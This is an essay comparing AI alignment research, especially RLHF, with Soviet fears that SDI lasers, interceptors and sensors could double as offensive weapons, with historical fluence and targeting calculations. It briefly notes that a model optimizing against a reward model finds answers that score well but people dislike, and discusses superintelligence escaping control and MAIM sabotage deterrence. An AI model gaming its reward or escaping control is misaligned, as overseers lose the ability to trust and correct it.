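# Alignment Methods as Sources of AI Capability, Compared with Soviet Fears of SDI Components as Weapons

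## Missile defense, alignment and the question that joins them

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US research program to develop defenses, many of them space-based, against ballistic missiles. Soviet officials objected that such defenses would let the United States attack without fear of retaliation, and that components such as lasers, interceptors and sensors might also work as weapons against satellites or targets on the ground.

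Alignment is the branch of AI research that aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. Its best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made models both better behaved and more useful. Alignment therefore resembles missile defense in that a tool for protection also gives its owner new power. One can argue that a breakthrough in alignment would unsettle relations between rival states much as a working missile shield would have. The question is whether this resemblance strengthens that argument.

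### Mutual vulnerability and the ABM Treaty

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which neither side can protect itself from grave harm, so both have reason for restraint. Its nuclear form is mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an article on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, says this prevails when each side recognizes that both could answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage. Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, made the idea the basis of policy. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he called deterrence of a Soviet attack the foundation of American security, and thought it required forces that could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of the enemy's force that it cannot retaliate effectively.

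The hope was that countries would not rush into war. Sankaran (2025) explains in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* that a country sure it can retaliate has no need to start a war merely because it fears annihilation if it waits.

A perfect shield would upset mutual deterrence, and so would a mediocre one whose owner also had a large offensive force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 80. The shield would hardly matter against an all-out attack. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 920 warheads on the ground, the shield might stop the remaining 80. Because the first country can foresee this, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

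In calmer times, a state facing a missile defense has a reason to build more weapons. In a September 1967 speech, excerpted in the University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, McNamara warned that a heavy American system would push the Soviets to expand their offensive forces until they had canceled the advantage. The United States was already behaving this way. During the 1960s, Sankaran writes, Pentagon planners prepared for a Soviet defense better than even the high-end intelligence estimates, and the Pentagon's research director testified in 1968 that the country had acquired missiles with several independently aimed warheads to stay ahead of whatever the Soviets might do. The planners had judged that the ability to destroy 20 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry was enough for deterrence. By the late 1960s, the arsenal could destroy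 50 percent of the population and 80 percent of industry. This buildup was a response to a defense that mostly did not exist, which matters for AI because the breakthrough in question does not exist either.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It barred each country from building a nationwide defense or the base for one. Each could keep two small sites, one around its capital and one at a field of missile silos, at least 1,300 kilometers apart and with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), cut the two sites to one. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the purpose was to leave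 each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defenses.

Two provisions bear on SDI in particular. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VI forbade the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter ballistic missiles, because some negotiators worried that either side might upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to do so. The negotiators therefore already cared about what a component could become as well as what its owner called it. A decade later, the Soviets worried that missile defenses could be turned into weapons of attack.

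### What SDI proposed

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He ordered a long-term research program, expected it to take decades, and said it would respect the ABM Treaty. He named no particular technology.

He also conceded the main objection in advance, saying that defenses raise certain problems and that, "if paired with offensive systems, they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy." Yet in the same speech he promised to preserve the nuclear deterrent and modernize America's strategic forces while the research went on. For some decades, then, his plan was to pair defenses with offensive weapons, which he had admitted could look aggressive, whatever he hoped would follow.

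SDI never produced an operable missile shield, though it had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century, according to the Center for History and New Media. The ABM Treaty outlasted the program by some years. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

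### Alignment and how RLHF works

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to help users. It may well follow a question with four more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. RLHF turns this predictor into an assistant, usually in four steps.

1. People write demonstrations, that is, good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
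2. The model produces several answers to each of many requests, and people rank the answers from best to worst.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so equal scores mean 50 percent and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices that people made.
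4. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model toward the kind of answer that scores well. The developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1. They need it because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that optimizes hard against it will find answers that score well and that people dislike.

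No step in RLHF is specific to safety. The procedure trains a model toward whatever the rankers prefer, which may be a polite refusal to help with a poison, a correct piece of code, or a clear summary. This is why RLHF can be both an alignment method and a source of capability. Experiments are needed to determine how much ability the training adds.

An alignment breakthrough would be a method that lets a state trust a system far more capable than its overseers. RLHF is not such a method, because it relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that gets harder as systems become more capable than the people judging them. Evidence about RLHF applies to such a breakthrough only by extrapolation, which deserves little weight without an argument that the two would resemble each other.

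### The analogy

Missile defense would free a state from the fear of retaliation, much as an alignment breakthrough would free it from the fear of losing control of its own AI. In both cases, a technical success removes a danger that had held the state back.

How much restraint an alignment breakthrough would remove depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats loss of control as the default outcome if developers soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically relevant activity. A government that agreed would have an excellent reason to hold back, which a breakthrough would remove, while a government that thought the danger small would have little restraint to lose. The threat of nuclear retaliation did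 not depend on this kind of argument, because governments had already seen what the bombs did.

A second complication is that an AI that escapes American control threatens everyone, whereas an American missile shield would have protected the United States from Soviet missiles. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a US superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China, which would be no better for China than American dominance. If so, an American alignment breakthrough does not obviously make China worse off in the case where the United States builds the system, but it does change the chance that the United States builds it.

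The best-known proposal for AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. States would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the clearest trigger as an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A rival might want to stop one because the state that starts it may win outright, or because that state may lose control of the result. An alignment breakthrough would weaken only the second reason. Hendrycks and Khoja also stress that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so the sabotage comes before the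 dangerous system exists. Barnett and Scher, who call a similar scenario "Threat of Sabotage," think it is stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Other critics doubt that threats of sabotage would deter at all.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of alignment with missile defense, so the argument has to join two separate literatures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and its discussion of security strategy covers arms races, deterrence, the Space Race and controls on chips. Writing about AI does mention missile defense, but for other purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja list advanced anti-missile technology among the "superweapons" that a superintelligence might invent for its owner. A report on misalignment in national security by CNAS (2026), a Washington think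 tank, cites the 1991 software failure in which a Patriot missile battery's timing error let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The nearest thing to a shield within MAIM is the hardening of datacenters against attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation, but they give no such warning about alignment research.

### Lost restraint and added power

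A protective tool can cause instability in two ways. The first is lost restraint, in which protection frees the tool's owner from a danger that had held it back. A shield that stops retaliating missiles does this even if it can do nothing else. The second is added power, in which the tool itself gives its owner new means to harm or outdo a rival. An orbiting laser that can burn a satellite does this even if it never stops a missile.

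A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), helps to keep the two apart. A first strike pays once the value of victory exceeds a threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction that follows if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. A lower threshold means more temptation. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.1, which are again invented numbers, the threshold is 910. A shield that cuts D to 20 lowers it to 190 through lost restraint. If the shield instead stops no missiles, but its components help destroy enemy missiles on the ground and so raise π to 0.5, the threshold falls to 102 through added power. With both effects together it is 22. The formula shows why a state might fear the components of a leaky shield as much as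 the shield, though it proves nothing about real governments, which do not gamble by expected value.

Protection and advantage are harder to separate in AI. In the race the paper describes, a leader whose AGI turns out aligned dominates its rival, and a leader who fails at alignment brings ruin on both. Better alignment therefore raises the odds of dominance by as much as it lowers the odds of ruin, even if alignment methods serve only a protective function. Their dual character depends on a further question, whether they also give their owner new capabilities. RLHF, for example, could make models more useful without changing the fear of losing control. Evidence that alignment methods improve models is evidence of added power, but it does not show that any state has lost a reason for restraint.

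### Four ways alignment can add power

Alignment can draw out abilities that a model already has. A pretrained model may be able to produce the right answer but fail to do so until it goes through RLHF. The ability already existed if someone could have obtained the same performance from the pretrained model with enough patience and clever prompting. In that case, a rival who feared the model's abilities should have feared them already, although a state that can use an ability every time is better off than one that has to prompt repeatedly to get it.

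Alignment training can also teach a model a skill it lacked and that no amount of prompting would have drawn out. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from drawing out an existing ability, because one procedure can do both at once and because failing to elicit an ability does not prove its absence. The distinction still matters a good deal to a rival. New abilities would make alignment research a direct source of strength, whereas drawing out existing ones only shortens the time until somebody finds them by other means.

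An alignment method may make a system fit to release without making the model more capable. A developer who has held back a capable but erratic system can deploy it once it behaves reliably, and its owner then gains power from using it. This case does not belong clearly to either of the two routes, because the developer held the system back out of fear and alignment removed that fear. Counting it as both lost restraint and added power would count the same effect twice.

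Finally, alignment can make a system obey any goal its owner sets, including a hostile one. The definition of alignment refers to what developers or users intend and does not limit what they may intend. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), an advocacy piece, treats this obedience as an advantage, arguing that America cannot win an AI race until it can guarantee that its systems will loyally pursue American goals. That argument would not reassure a rival government. Of the four, obedience is closest to the Soviet complaint about SDI, because the owner of a space laser could also turn it to hostile use by choosing a different target, if the beam were powerful enough to damage it.

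## What calculations showed SDI lasers, interceptors and sensors could do as weapons

Whether an orbiting laser could damage something on the ground depends largely on its fluence, the energy it delivers to each square centimeter of the target. A missile defense needs a high fluence because it has only a few minutes to burn through the skins of perhaps a thousand rockets. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, estimated that a solid-fuel missile designed with reasonable care could withstand about 10 kilojoules per square centimeter (kJ/cm²), and that the large liquid-fuel missiles the Soviets then had might fail at 1 kJ/cm² or less. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, wrote the paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. He had full access to classified studies but thought that well-known physics gave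 an adequate picture. He warned that his designs were only illustrations, since nobody had built anything close to these weapons.

### A laser in orbit

A laser beam spreads as it travels, and even perfect optics cannot stop this. The radius of the smallest possible spot is

r = 1.22 × wavelength × range / mirror diameter

Carter's main example was a hydrogen fluoride laser, which is powered by the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine and emits infrared light at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers. He assumed a 20-megawatt laser with a 10-meter mirror, orbiting at an altitude of 1,000 km, so a target directly below would be 1,000 km away. The calculation here uses 25 megawatts, the figure the historian Peter Westwick used in a similar example in *The strategic offense initiative* (2008).

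1. The radius of the spot is 1.22 × 0.0000027 m × 1,000,000 m / 10 m, or about 0.33 meters.
2. The area of the spot is about 3,400 square centimeters.
3. Each square centimeter receives 25,000 kilowatts / 3,400, or about 7.3 kilowatts.
4. The target therefore receives 1 kJ/cm² in about 0.14 seconds.

OTA's 1985 chapter *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* gives only 0.04 seconds for a 20-megawatt laser at the same range. That figure counts just the bright center of the spot, about 0.3 meters across, where most of the energy falls. The 0.14-second figure is more cautious because it spreads the energy out to the first dark ring around that center.

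Doubling the range quadruples the area of the spot, so the beam weakens quickly with distance.

| Range | Spot radius | Power per cm² | Time to deliver 1 kJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.33 m | 7.3 kW | 0.14 s |
| 2,000 km | 0.66 m | 1.8 kW | 0.55 s |
| 4,000 km | 1.3 m | 0.46 kW | 2.2 s |
| 40,000 km | 13 m | 0.0046 kW | 218 s |

Paper and dry leaves catch fire at roughly a few tens of joules per square centimeter if the heat arrives quickly, according to studies of fires after nuclear explosions. A fluence of 1 kJ/cm² is perhaps 30 times as much. Westwick calls it far more than enough to ignite combustibles or kill people.

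The spot is less than a meter wide, though. If ignition takes 30 joules per square centimeter, a 25-megawatt beam can heat about 80 square meters to ignition each second, and it would need two weeks to cover a city of 100 square kilometers. So a laser could not burn a city by heating everything at once, as a nuclear fireball does. It would have to light many separate fires and rely on them to spread.

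### Air and cloud

The laser in this example would struggle to light even one of those fires, because air absorbs its light. Carter calculated that most of the light would reach an altitude of about 10 km but expected it to be of little use below that. This limit did not matter for missile defense, since the laser would probably not be ready to fire until the missiles had climbed that high. A laser that works well against missiles can therefore be poorly suited to attacking the ground. Replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier and more expensive isotope, lengthens the wavelength to 3.8 micrometers. Light at that wavelength passes through air more easily but requires a bigger mirror.

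Other designs had to use light that passes through air. Carter described lasers on mountaintops, each with a power of 400 megawatts and a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometers, which is visible light. Large relay mirrors in high orbit would reflect the beams around the curve of the earth, and 5-meter mirrors in lower orbits would focus them on missiles. He expected about a tenth of the power, 40 megawatts, to reach the missile. Since the light must pass up through the whole atmosphere to reach the first mirror, it could also come back down. Turbulence would spread the beam less on the way down, because the air that bends the light is close to the target. Of all the SDI lasers, this kind best fits the fear of an attack on ground targets, although the lasers of the time fell short of the necessary power by several orders of magnitude.

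Thick cloud would stop the visible beam too, so Carter proposed twelve mountaintop sites to ensure that at least four would always have clear skies. Robert English, a critic of SDI, argued in the *Washington Post* in 1987 that an attacker, unlike a defender, can wait for good weather. Samuel Cohen, a defense consultant known as the father of the neutron bomb, answered him in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation. He wrote that the United States had neither the policy nor the forces for a first strike, and that once a war had begun it would be ridiculous to wait for the weather. His reply misses English's point, which concerned an attacker who picks the day. But cloud would still limit such an attacker considerably, since a country as large as the Soviet Union will seldom have clear skies over all its cities at once.

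### Could lasers burn cities?

The fullest case that SDI components could serve as weapons was a seven-page paper of May 1985 by Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli for R&D Associates, a think tank that had split off from the RAND Corporation. Neither man was an obvious opponent of strategic weapons. Latter had written a book with Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, that played down the dangers of radioactivity, and he had introduced the idea of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile.

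According to Westwick, analysts calculated how much heat a given number of orbiting lasers would deliver to an area on the ground, allowing for beam spread and turbulence. They also considered what might catch fire first, including people's clothes. They asked whether Soviet lasers would burn down American cities, and their answer was "almost certainly yes." They concluded that a system powerful enough for missile defense could burn each city in minutes and the whole country in minutes to hours. The United States could then only threaten to retaliate, so missile defense, which Reagan had offered as an escape from deterrence, would have produced another form of deterrence based on lasers instead of warheads.

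A rough calculation shows that setting fires across a city within minutes is not absurd. Suppose the attacker wants one fire in every hectare of a city of 100 square kilometers, or 10,000 fires. At 30 joules per square centimeter, the example laser needs about 0.004 seconds for each fire, a total of 40 seconds. Aiming takes much longer. OTA's chapter treats one second as a demanding target for moving a beam from one missile to the next, though smaller movements might be easier. If each new aim takes one second and 15 lasers share the work, the job takes about 11 minutes. Fifteen is the number of lasers Carter's system would have needed in position to stop a simultaneous launch of 1,400 Soviet missiles. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a laser whose light reaches the ground.

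The calculation leaves open whether 10,000 small fires would merge into one large one. The lasers could add little heat of their own. By Carter's optimistic estimate, a hydrogen fluoride system that could destroy 1,000 missiles would need some 10 million kilograms of chemicals in orbit, and each kilogram would yield less than one megajoule of light. All that light would carry at most 1/400 of the energy of a one-megaton warhead. Nearly all the destruction would have to come from the city's own fuel, so it would depend on wind, rain, building materials and the skill of firefighters. Latter and Martinelli's "almost certainly" seems too strong given so many unknowns, and they themselves wrote, "Almost every statement in this brief report requires further study," in a passage that the Heritage Foundation paper quotes against those who cited them.

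Cohen also objects, fairly, that Latter and Martinelli did not estimate the cost of such an attack or compare it with other weapons. He argues that burning cities would contradict American targeting policy, which for nearly two decades had given priority to military, political and economic targets. But a Soviet planner could hardly have relied on that policy, since the United States could change it faster than it could change its satellites. Cohen also suggests that if engineers could build mirrors good enough to relay a powerful beam, the Soviets could put similar mirrors on the ground to deflect it. This might protect a few important buildings, but mirrors could not cover a whole city.

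His best argument is that the United States could already destroy Soviet cities with nuclear missiles, in any weather.

### The Academy physicists

Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences reached a similar view through more technical analysis. The State Department had asked the Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control for scientific advice, and Latter and Martinelli's paper had interested the committee. In March 1986 Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin briefed the department. Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser, and Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb.

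According to Westwick, they judged lasers inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. They thought soft targets, such as aircraft or submarines in port, were likelier. Perhaps the most potent use would be to blind soldiers or civilians over large areas. The eye focuses light onto a tiny patch of the retina, so blinding takes far less energy than burning, and an attacker could spread the beam over a much wider area. The hydrogen fluoride laser could not blind people this way, because the front of the eye absorbs its light. Visible lasers could, and they are also the ones that get through the air. The passage on blinding troubled two people who reviewed the briefing paper before it circulated.

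The physicists concluded that these weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz had suggested that the United States might negotiate limits on them while keeping SDI, but the committee saw no need for that. American officials could credibly say that the program neither emphasized nor intended offensive uses, though the physicists admitted that this raised the problem of intent versus capability. Their technical judgment holds up well, but it concerns whether a sensible American government would build these weapons for attack, while a rival has to consider what they could do if a less sensible government had them.

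### Soft military targets and hardened silos

A parked bomber has a thin metal skin much like a missile's, so a beam that could destroy a missile could presumably destroy the bomber too, if it reached the ground. Bombers and submarines carry part of a country's retaliatory force, so this matters for more than conventional war. Carter listed a proposal for satellites that would track Soviet bombers, radar planes and airborne command posts and attack them in flight with lasers. Aircraft in flight are easier to reach than buildings because they are above much of the air and cloud. Carter called this the most ambitious scheme of its kind, but did not vouch for any such scheme.

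The Heritage Foundation paper is subtitled "A Shield, Not a Sword," but in it Cohen saw considerable promise in SDI technologies as offensive conventional weapons against targets such as tactical aircraft, radar planes, battlefield missiles and command centers. He expected that armies might fire high-energy lasers from the ground, from aircraft or from low orbit. He had in mind a war in Western Europe or elsewhere outside the Soviet Union, where he expected weaker defenses. The same lasers could physically have been fired at targets a few hundred kilometers further east, inside the Soviet Union.

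Silos would be much harder to destroy than missiles in flight. Suppose that a silo has a steel cover one meter thick. Melting through it would take about 1,000 kJ/cm², a hundred times what Carter thought a well-built missile could absorb in flight. The example laser would need more than two minutes, even if the air absorbed none of the beam, the steel reflected none of it and the molten metal somehow left the hole. The real time would be longer, and the missile's owner could launch in the meantime. A weapon this slow would be nearly useless for a silo attack, which has to destroy the missiles before they leave.

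Cohen added that the United States had too few warheads for a first strike in any case. He counted 1,040 accurate enough to threaten silos and estimated that a strike would need 4,200, or three for each Soviet land-based missile. The arithmetic is reasonable for 1988, but the United States was then enlarging its arsenal, and lasers or interceptors would take years to deploy.

### X-ray lasers, particle beams and microwaves

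Some SDI weapons could not have threatened targets on the ground. An X-ray laser would use a nuclear explosion to drive a pulse of X-rays down a bundle of thin rods. By Carter's calculation, a perfect one with a one-megaton bomb could deliver 300 kJ/cm² across a spot 200 meters wide at 10,000 km. But because air stops X-rays, he assumed missiles would be safe from them below an altitude of about 80 km. He thought beams of neutral atoms could attack nothing below about 160 km, because even very thin air strips the atoms of their electrons and the earth's magnetic field then bends the beam away.

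The same weapons would be formidable in space. Carter thought that boost-phase defense (destroying missiles while their engines still burn) would need a nearly perfect X-ray laser, but a much poorer one would still make a potent anti-satellite weapon. A particle beam penetrates several centimeters into its target and can ruin electronics without melting anything. Carter's example beam, which delivers 400 watts per square centimeter at 2,000 km, would need about five seconds to damage a missile's structure. It would destroy unprotected electronics in about a tenth of a second, since *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* puts the dose required at some tens of joules per square centimeter.

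Microwaves pass through air. Westwick describes a scenario in which a one-kiloton nuclear device in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, sends out a microwave beam that burns out electronics over an area bigger than Moscow. Teller wrote to Reagan in 1982 that space-based beams could devastate civilian and military equipment across very large areas. Nobody had built such weapons, and Carter thought the effect of microwaves very uncertain. A missile's metal skin would keep them out unless they entered through an antenna or another opening, and he considered them a means of harassment. But ordinary civilian electronics seldom have a sealed metal skin, so a city might be an easier target than a missile. Carter also mentioned that microwave generators might attack the American command and control system.

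A weapon that wrecks electronics but kills few people directly is much less destructive than a warhead, so a government may be more willing to use it. Westwick notes that it might be hard to justify a nuclear attack on New York in response to a microwave attack on Moscow.

### Interceptors and Brilliant Pebbles

An interceptor destroys a missile by running into it. In Carter's example, a small rocket propels a 15-kilogram homing vehicle away from its carrier satellite at 5 km per second. The vehicle needs no explosive, because at that speed even a 10-kilogram object carries 125 megajoules, about as much energy as a 25-megawatt laser emits in five seconds.

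This is less impressive against targets on the ground. A 15-kilogram object would lose speed on the way down, but even if it struck the surface at the orbital speed of 8 km per second, it would release about 480 megajoules, equal to some 115 kilograms of TNT. That is enough to wreck a building, but perhaps one eight-millionth of the energy of a one-megaton warhead. The Heritage Foundation paper accepts that engineers could protect such a weapon from burning up, but predicts that drag would slow it and make it less accurate. Cohen also doubted that a small interceptor could carry the kind of guidance that strategic warheads use.

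An interceptor's own guidance would be useless against a silo. The interceptors OTA describes find their targets by the glare of a rocket's exhaust or by an object's warmth against the cold of space. A silo has no exhaust and is surrounded by many objects at about the same temperature. OTA was also unsure whether infrared sensors would work in the upper atmosphere, where friction would heat the sensor's window.

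The same reasoning applies to Brilliant Pebbles, a later SDI proposal for a large number of small interceptors, each orbiting alone with its own sensors instead of sharing a carrier satellite. A modest push would have been enough to bring a pebble down from low orbit. But it was light and had no warhead, and because its targets were missiles above the dense air, its designers had no reason to give it a heat shield or the means to find a building. To turn pebbles into weapons against the ground, engineers would have had to replace most of their design, and the result would have been a small conventional bomb that was very expensive to deliver. Satellites are the exception, because anything that can hit an accelerating rocket can probably hit an object that moves along a predictable path.

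### Why satellites were easier targets

The United States had already adapted a missile defense weapon to attack satellites. In May 1962, McNamara told the Army to modify the Nike-Zeus, an interceptor developed to stop ballistic missiles, for this purpose. In June 1984, the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment steered an interceptor into a target outside the atmosphere. The Air Force's air-launched anti-satellite weapon used similar technology, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*.

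Satellites are easier targets than warheads. A warhead has to survive the heat of reentry, resists beams better than the missile that launched it, and may travel among hundreds of decoys. A defense must also deal with thousands of warheads in about half an hour, at a time the attacker chooses. Carter called satellites in effect fixed targets because their orbits are predictable, and he thought it impractical to harden large ones against beams from every direction at all times. An attacker also has few satellites to hit and plenty of time to do it.

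Satellites also take far less energy to disable than missiles. A few watts per square centimeter, roughly 20 or 30 times normal sunlight in space, could upset an unshielded satellite's temperature control if the beam stayed on it long enough. By the table above, the 25-megawatt laser would still deliver about 4.6 watts per square centimeter at 40,000 km, which is more than the altitude of geosynchronous orbit. With perfect optics and steady aim, the same laser that must be re-aimed quickly from one missile to the next at 2,000 km could disable satellites almost anywhere around the earth, since no air or cloud would interfere.

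A laser system could therefore fail badly as a missile shield and still be an excellent anti-satellite weapon. Carter wrote that effective beam weapons for missile defense virtually presuppose potent anti-satellite weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment considered missile defense and anti-satellite weapons so closely related that it issued a companion report, *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985). It expected the future of anti-satellite weapons to depend strongly on how space-based missile defense developed.

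Carter concluded from this that the satellites of a missile defense would themselves be vulnerable, and that an attacker would only need to open a hole in the constellation above its own missile fields. In one of his scenarios, the Soviets build X-ray lasers a hundred times dimmer than the ideal and launch several at once. A few get above the dense lower atmosphere, where they can fire at American laser satellites 10,000 km away, and the Soviet missiles then pass through the gap.

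The more serious danger for relations between rival states is an attack on the satellites that warn of missile launches or carry orders to nuclear forces. Carter listed warning, communications, navigation and the detection of nuclear explosions among the functions that the American ability to retaliate relied on. Disabling the enemy's satellites would make a first strike more likely to disarm the enemy without adding warheads, which means a higher π in the previous section's formula for preemption. Carter also noted that the superpowers might attack satellites in conflicts short of nuclear war, so the weapon might be used where a missile shield would not be.

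### What sensors could add to an attack

Sensors do no direct harm, but every other component relies on them. Infrared sensors on satellites already watched for the exhaust of rising missiles in the early 1980s, but a missile defense would have needed much better ones. Carter calculated that an infrared telescope with a 5-meter mirror could locate a missile's exhaust only to within about 5 meters at a range of 5,000 km, too coarse for a narrow laser beam. He therefore expected the system to include a laser radar, which shines a weak laser at the target and observes the reflection through a telescope. With visible light and a 5-meter mirror, it could make out details of about 12 centimeters at 1,000 km. That would help to pick out the weak point of a satellite, or an aircraft on a runway in clear weather.

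Launch sensors could be useful in a first strike too. OTA's analysts thought it might be possible to tell where a rising missile came from, roughly where it was headed and what type it was. An attacker with that knowledge could see which silos were already empty and save its next warheads for the others. Carter considered a Soviet first strike with X-ray lasers launched alongside it. The lasers could shoot down American missiles launched before the Soviet warheads landed, depriving the United States of the option to launch under attack. They would need immediate data on the missiles' locations.

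Mobile missiles would have been the most valuable targets for a better sensor to find. The newest Soviet land-based missiles in 1988, the SS-24 and SS-25, were mobile, and Cohen cited the difficulty of tracking them as a reason SDI weapons would have little value against Soviet forces. Sensors that could track them would have removed much of their protection. But a plume sensor detects a missile only after it fires, and laser radar cannot penetrate cloud or forest, so the sensors SDI needed for defense would not have found a mobile missile that stayed under the trees.

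## What Soviet documents show about the fear of space-strike weapons

Soviet officials seldom called SDI by its name. They spoke of "space-strike weapons," a term that Westwick traces to the Soviet military and that covered devices in orbit able to hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Using the term meant classing the American shield as an offensive weapon, whether or not it could physically work as one, so the term alone is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. Their letters, the records of their meetings with Reagan and the papers of the Soviet arms industry are better evidence, although they do not all support the same conclusion.

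### The charge of offensive use

In 1983, a study group under Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who ran the main Soviet space science institute, and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin drafted a report on Reagan's plan. According to Westwick, the group warned in the draft that engineers could design a space-based system for a first strike as well as for destroying missiles after launch. The version published in 1984 included a chapter on attacks on ground targets. The group thought beams would be especially useful for blinding command centers and cutting communications at the start of a war, because they reach their targets almost instantly. This claim was more modest than Latter and Martinelli's about burning cities, and more plausible, at least for communications that ran through satellites.

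Soviet scientists also argued that SDI would be very expensive and that missiles could probably get past it. Spinning a missile spreads a laser's heat around its body, a faster-burning booster leaves the defense less time to shoot, and decoys make it waste shots. Westwick asks why Moscow fought so hard against a shield its own experts thought it could evade. Part of the answer is that the shield's components could threaten satellites even if it failed to stop missiles, so it was consistent to doubt the shield and still fear its components.

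Soviet negotiators consistently sought to ban anti-satellite weapons, missile defenses in space, and weapons designed to hit targets in the atmosphere or on the ground from space. If the Soviets had worried only about missile defense, they would have had no need to ask for a ban on weapons that strike the ground. But they gave up little by asking, since Washington denied wanting such weapons.

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made this charge in a June 1985 letter to Reagan. He began with the familiar argument that a large missile defense would destabilize the relationship between the two countries, and that uncertainty alone would lead both to build more nuclear weapons. He then raised "another aspect" of SDI, which he thought military experts had noticed but the public had not. He wrote that the United States was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" for use in space, no less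 dangerous than nuclear weapons. He warned that lasers could replace ballistic missiles in an almost instantaneous disarming first strike.

Taken literally, this claim was wrong, because lasers were far too slow to destroy missiles in their silos. Gorbachev may have believed it anyway, or may have been repeating what his arms industry told him. The Americans took little notice at the time. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, Shultz passed the letter on and commented that at first glance it contained nothing particularly new.

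In public, Soviet officials usually made the older complaint that SDI would remove a restraint on the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported their argument that space-based defenses would let the United States deliver a knockout first strike without fear of retaliation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing Tensions to Soar* covered a speech he gave to Nobel laureates before the Geneva summit. Gorbachev used the term "space-strike weapons" in it, but his accusation was that Washington sought military and technological superiority. A few months later, according to Papers Past's *‘Star wars’ in way of U.S.-Soviet deal*, Moscow was still saying that the purpose of SDI was a first-strike advantage.

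### Capability against intent

Gorbachev also wrote in his June letter that neither country would rely on assurances of good intentions where its security was at stake, and that each would judge a weapon by its capabilities rather than its stated mission.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985. Gorbachev accepted the idea of halving strategic arsenals but, according to the American record published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, insisted that any cuts go together with an agreement to halt an arms race in space. Reagan answered, as the Nuclear Museum summarizes it, that SDI was a defense and therefore not a space weapon. He had also proposed that each country open its strategic defense laboratories to the other. In his speech after the summit, reproduced by RRCHNM, a history center at George Mason University, he said that Soviet experts could then see firsthand that SDI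 involved no offensive weapons. A laboratory visit might have shown what the Americans were building in 1985, but it could not have shown what a president in 2000 would aim a finished laser at.

Gorbachev's persistence impressed some of the Americans. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced" and that they needed to address it. On November 28, Reagan wrote to Gorbachev that nobody could take these matters on faith. He then said that the United States had no intention of using its program to gain any advantage, an assurance Gorbachev could not verify.

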